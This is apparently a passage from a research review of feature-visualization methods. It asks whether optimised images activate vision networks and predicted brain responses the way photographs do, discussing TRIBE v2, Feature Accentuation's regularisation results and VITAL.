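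The paper measures only TRIBE v2's predicted responses, so we don't know what path the images take through V-JEPA 2. An image could contain a recognisable face while other patterns cause much of the activation. This is a concern because the textured colour image described earlier produced almost the same response (0.343). Researchers could test this by removing the fine texture from one copy of an optimised image and the eyes and mouth from another, then comparing the drops in the predicted response. They could also run the path check on V-JEPA 2's 40 layers.

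These are also predictions about the brain rather than measurements. Shinkle and Lescroart provide some evidence from real brains. They tested images on the people they had modelled, and also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. In three of five areas, including the face area, images made for that area produced significantly more activity than images made for other areas. Optimised images can therefore carry information that applies to new people. The study compared optimised images with each other, so it doesn't show whether they activate the brain more than photographs do.

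### Whether regularisers bring the paths closer

Geirhos and colleagues tested visualizations that already used Fourier parameterisation and random transformations, so these common remedies alone don't make the network process the images like photographs. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) tests a stronger constraint and measures its effect on the images' path through the network.

The method starts from a photograph $x_0$ and raises the activation while keeping the activations of an earlier layer, $f_\ell$, close to those for the photograph:

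$$L(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\|f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\|.$$

Each step averages this over 16 random transformations $\tau$, applying the same transformation to both images. The path measure is the Pearson correlation with photographs of the target class, averaged over all layers.

Conventional visualizations again scored poorly. With $\lambda = 0$, the paths of the accentuated images also moved away from those of photographs, even though the search had started from a photograph. A moderate penalty gave much higher similarity, and on average the accentuated images were closer to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. A strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers. This is direct evidence that regularisation can bring internal paths closer to those of photographs, though a stronger penalty does not always improve the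 match.

The images that *Feature Accentuation* calls "supernatural" may be better described as typical of their class. Suppose each photograph's activations are a pattern shared by the class plus individual variation of equal strength. Two photographs then correlate at 0.5, while the shared pattern alone correlates at 0.71 with either. An image that strengthens what the class has in common can therefore score higher than real photographs without being more natural.

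The result also doesn't carry over easily to visualizations that start from noise. The starting photograph already gives the search a natural path, and the penalty directly pulls internal activations towards that photograph's, so some of the improvement is built into the method. The experiment doesn't show whether jitter, total variation or a fixed spectrum would have a similar effect, but researchers could test this by running the path check while varying one at a time.

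VITAL would be an interesting case to test because its objective also uses natural activations. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the outputs of ResNet50's first and last blocks was enough to produce high-quality images. The path check would be fair on the blocks in between, since the loss doesn't match them directly. It should first sum activations over positions, because VITAL's objective doesn't depend on where they occur.

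Images with natural paths can still mislead. *Feature Accentuation*, for example, optimises a photograph of an iguana for the "school bus" logit. The result contains bus-like features, although the network had not associated any part of the original photograph with a bus. The paper therefore recommends showing the changes only where the original photograph already affected the unit.
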